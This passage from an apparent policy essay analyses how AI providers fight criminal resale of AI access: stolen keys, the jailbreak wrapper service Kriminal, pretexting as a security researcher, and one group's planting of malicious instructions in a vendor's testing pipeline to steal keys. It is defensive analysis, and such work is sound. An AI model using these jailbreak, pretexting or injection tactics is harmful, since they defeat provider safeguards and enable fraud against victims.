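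Microsoft presents this reaction as a sign of deterrence. It shows that the members were worried, but not that fewer people went on to steal AI keys. The trade in stolen access was flourishing in 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that seizing the group's web domains cut off its revenue, but gives no amount. It mentions no judgment, damages or arrests in this case, though it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two phishing-kit cases.

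The same strategy might be harder to use against a seller like Kriminal, whose operators apparently pay for their own accounts. Unlike a thief using a victim's key, a paying customer who breaks the rules had permission to use the service, so the provider may have to rely more on its contract. The contract would still be enough for the provider to close the account.

### Does fragmentation protect these services?

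ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each of its suppliers sees only its own part of the business. Cloudflare, which handles the site's traffic, doesn't know what the traffic is for. NowPayments sees a cryptocurrency payment but not what the customer bought. Google Cloud hosts the website, and other companies supply the models and web search. ThreatDown estimates that closing the service would take a dozen complaints to the suppliers' abuse departments.

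This is a fair description of most of the suppliers, but it understates what xAI could do alone. Kriminal's code lists xAI as the main engine for all its chats, and xAI receives the system prompt with every request, so it could recognise a jailbreak without knowing who hosts the website or processes the payments. If xAI closed the account, Kriminal would lose its main product, at least until its operators found a replacement.

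Finding another model might not take long, since Kriminal's code already lists others. Spreading requests across providers therefore does more to make Kriminal easy to rebuild than to make it hard to detect. A ban would disrupt it for longer if xAI, Anthropic and OpenRouter acted on the same day. The payment and hosting companies could then cite the model providers' findings as grounds for ending their own contracts.

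Storm-2139 had also prepared for the loss of an AI supplier. Microsoft alleges that two of the four named defendants ran relays for several companies' AI services. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google as other apparent targets. The lawsuit affected the group's shared website, whereas revoking Azure keys affected its access to only one supplier.

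### Privacy and security research

Better monitoring means companies read more of what their customers write. In the first base-rate example, employees would open the messages of almost 100,000 innocent customers to find 950 abusive accounts. Fewer false alarms would protect privacy and save money. Azure let its reviewers read only flagged messages and required a manager's approval for temporary access. Providers could also delete unflagged messages sooner, although investigators would then have less evidence if a stolen key was discovered weeks later.

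Security professionals may need a model to write an exploit for a system they have permission to test, and their request can look just like a criminal's. Attackers take advantage of this. Google describes a prompt in which APT31, a Chinese state-linked group, claimed to be a security researcher trying out a tool. Believing every such claim would make a provider's safeguards largely ineffective, but rejecting them all would drive away the people who find and fix software flaws.

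Verified-access programmes check professionals in advance and give them a model that refuses less. This also helps with monitoring, because reviewers can set aside many of the legitimate accounts that look most suspicious.

However, a real professional record doesn't prove good intentions. Anthropic describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and who also claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. One member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group had been an intern at a security company and was applying to another. Both might have passed a check of their experience.

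Criminals also try to steal privileged access. The group GTG-50020 stole an AI vendor's keys by planting malicious instructions in the system the vendor used for automated testing. The group then used the same infrastructure to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. It was seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but failed after trying more than a dozen approaches.

The provider should therefore supervise a verified account more closely than an ordinary one. It could issue the account to a named person, require a login that nobody can copy to another computer, and ask which systems the person has permission to test. It should also keep records of high-risk requests long enough to investigate a theft. Some firms will object because their tests reveal clients' weaknesses. As a compromise, the provider could encrypt the records and open them only after a specific alarm.

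### Where banned users go

Banning a seller from an API prevents less harm if the seller can switch to an equally good model. A banned seller can open a new account, buy stolen access, move to another provider or download an open-weight model. Almost any of these options is good enough for writing phishing emails, so monitoring by one company probably has little effect on the total number of frauds.

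Bans can still make the business less profitable. The seller has to find new access, adjust the jailbreak and explain the interruption to customers. Bans may also be one reason stolen AI accounts became more expensive in 2026. Higher costs matter most to sellers who charge a low flat fee.

Everyone else is also worse off when a seller moves to an open-weight model, because no API provider will see what the seller does next. A provider that has found a wrapper might learn more by watching it for a few days before closing the account, especially if the evidence could help identify the operator or warn victims. But the service would keep helping criminals in the meantime. Waiting is easier to justify when the bot writes spam than when someone is using the account to break into a hospital.

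Monitoring is most valuable for the closed models that are furthest ahead at hacking. A criminal who loses access to one of them can't download anything as good until an open model catches up, which may take months. Providers could therefore focus their strictest identity checks and most thorough reviews on those models, and give ordinary users of cheaper models more privacy.
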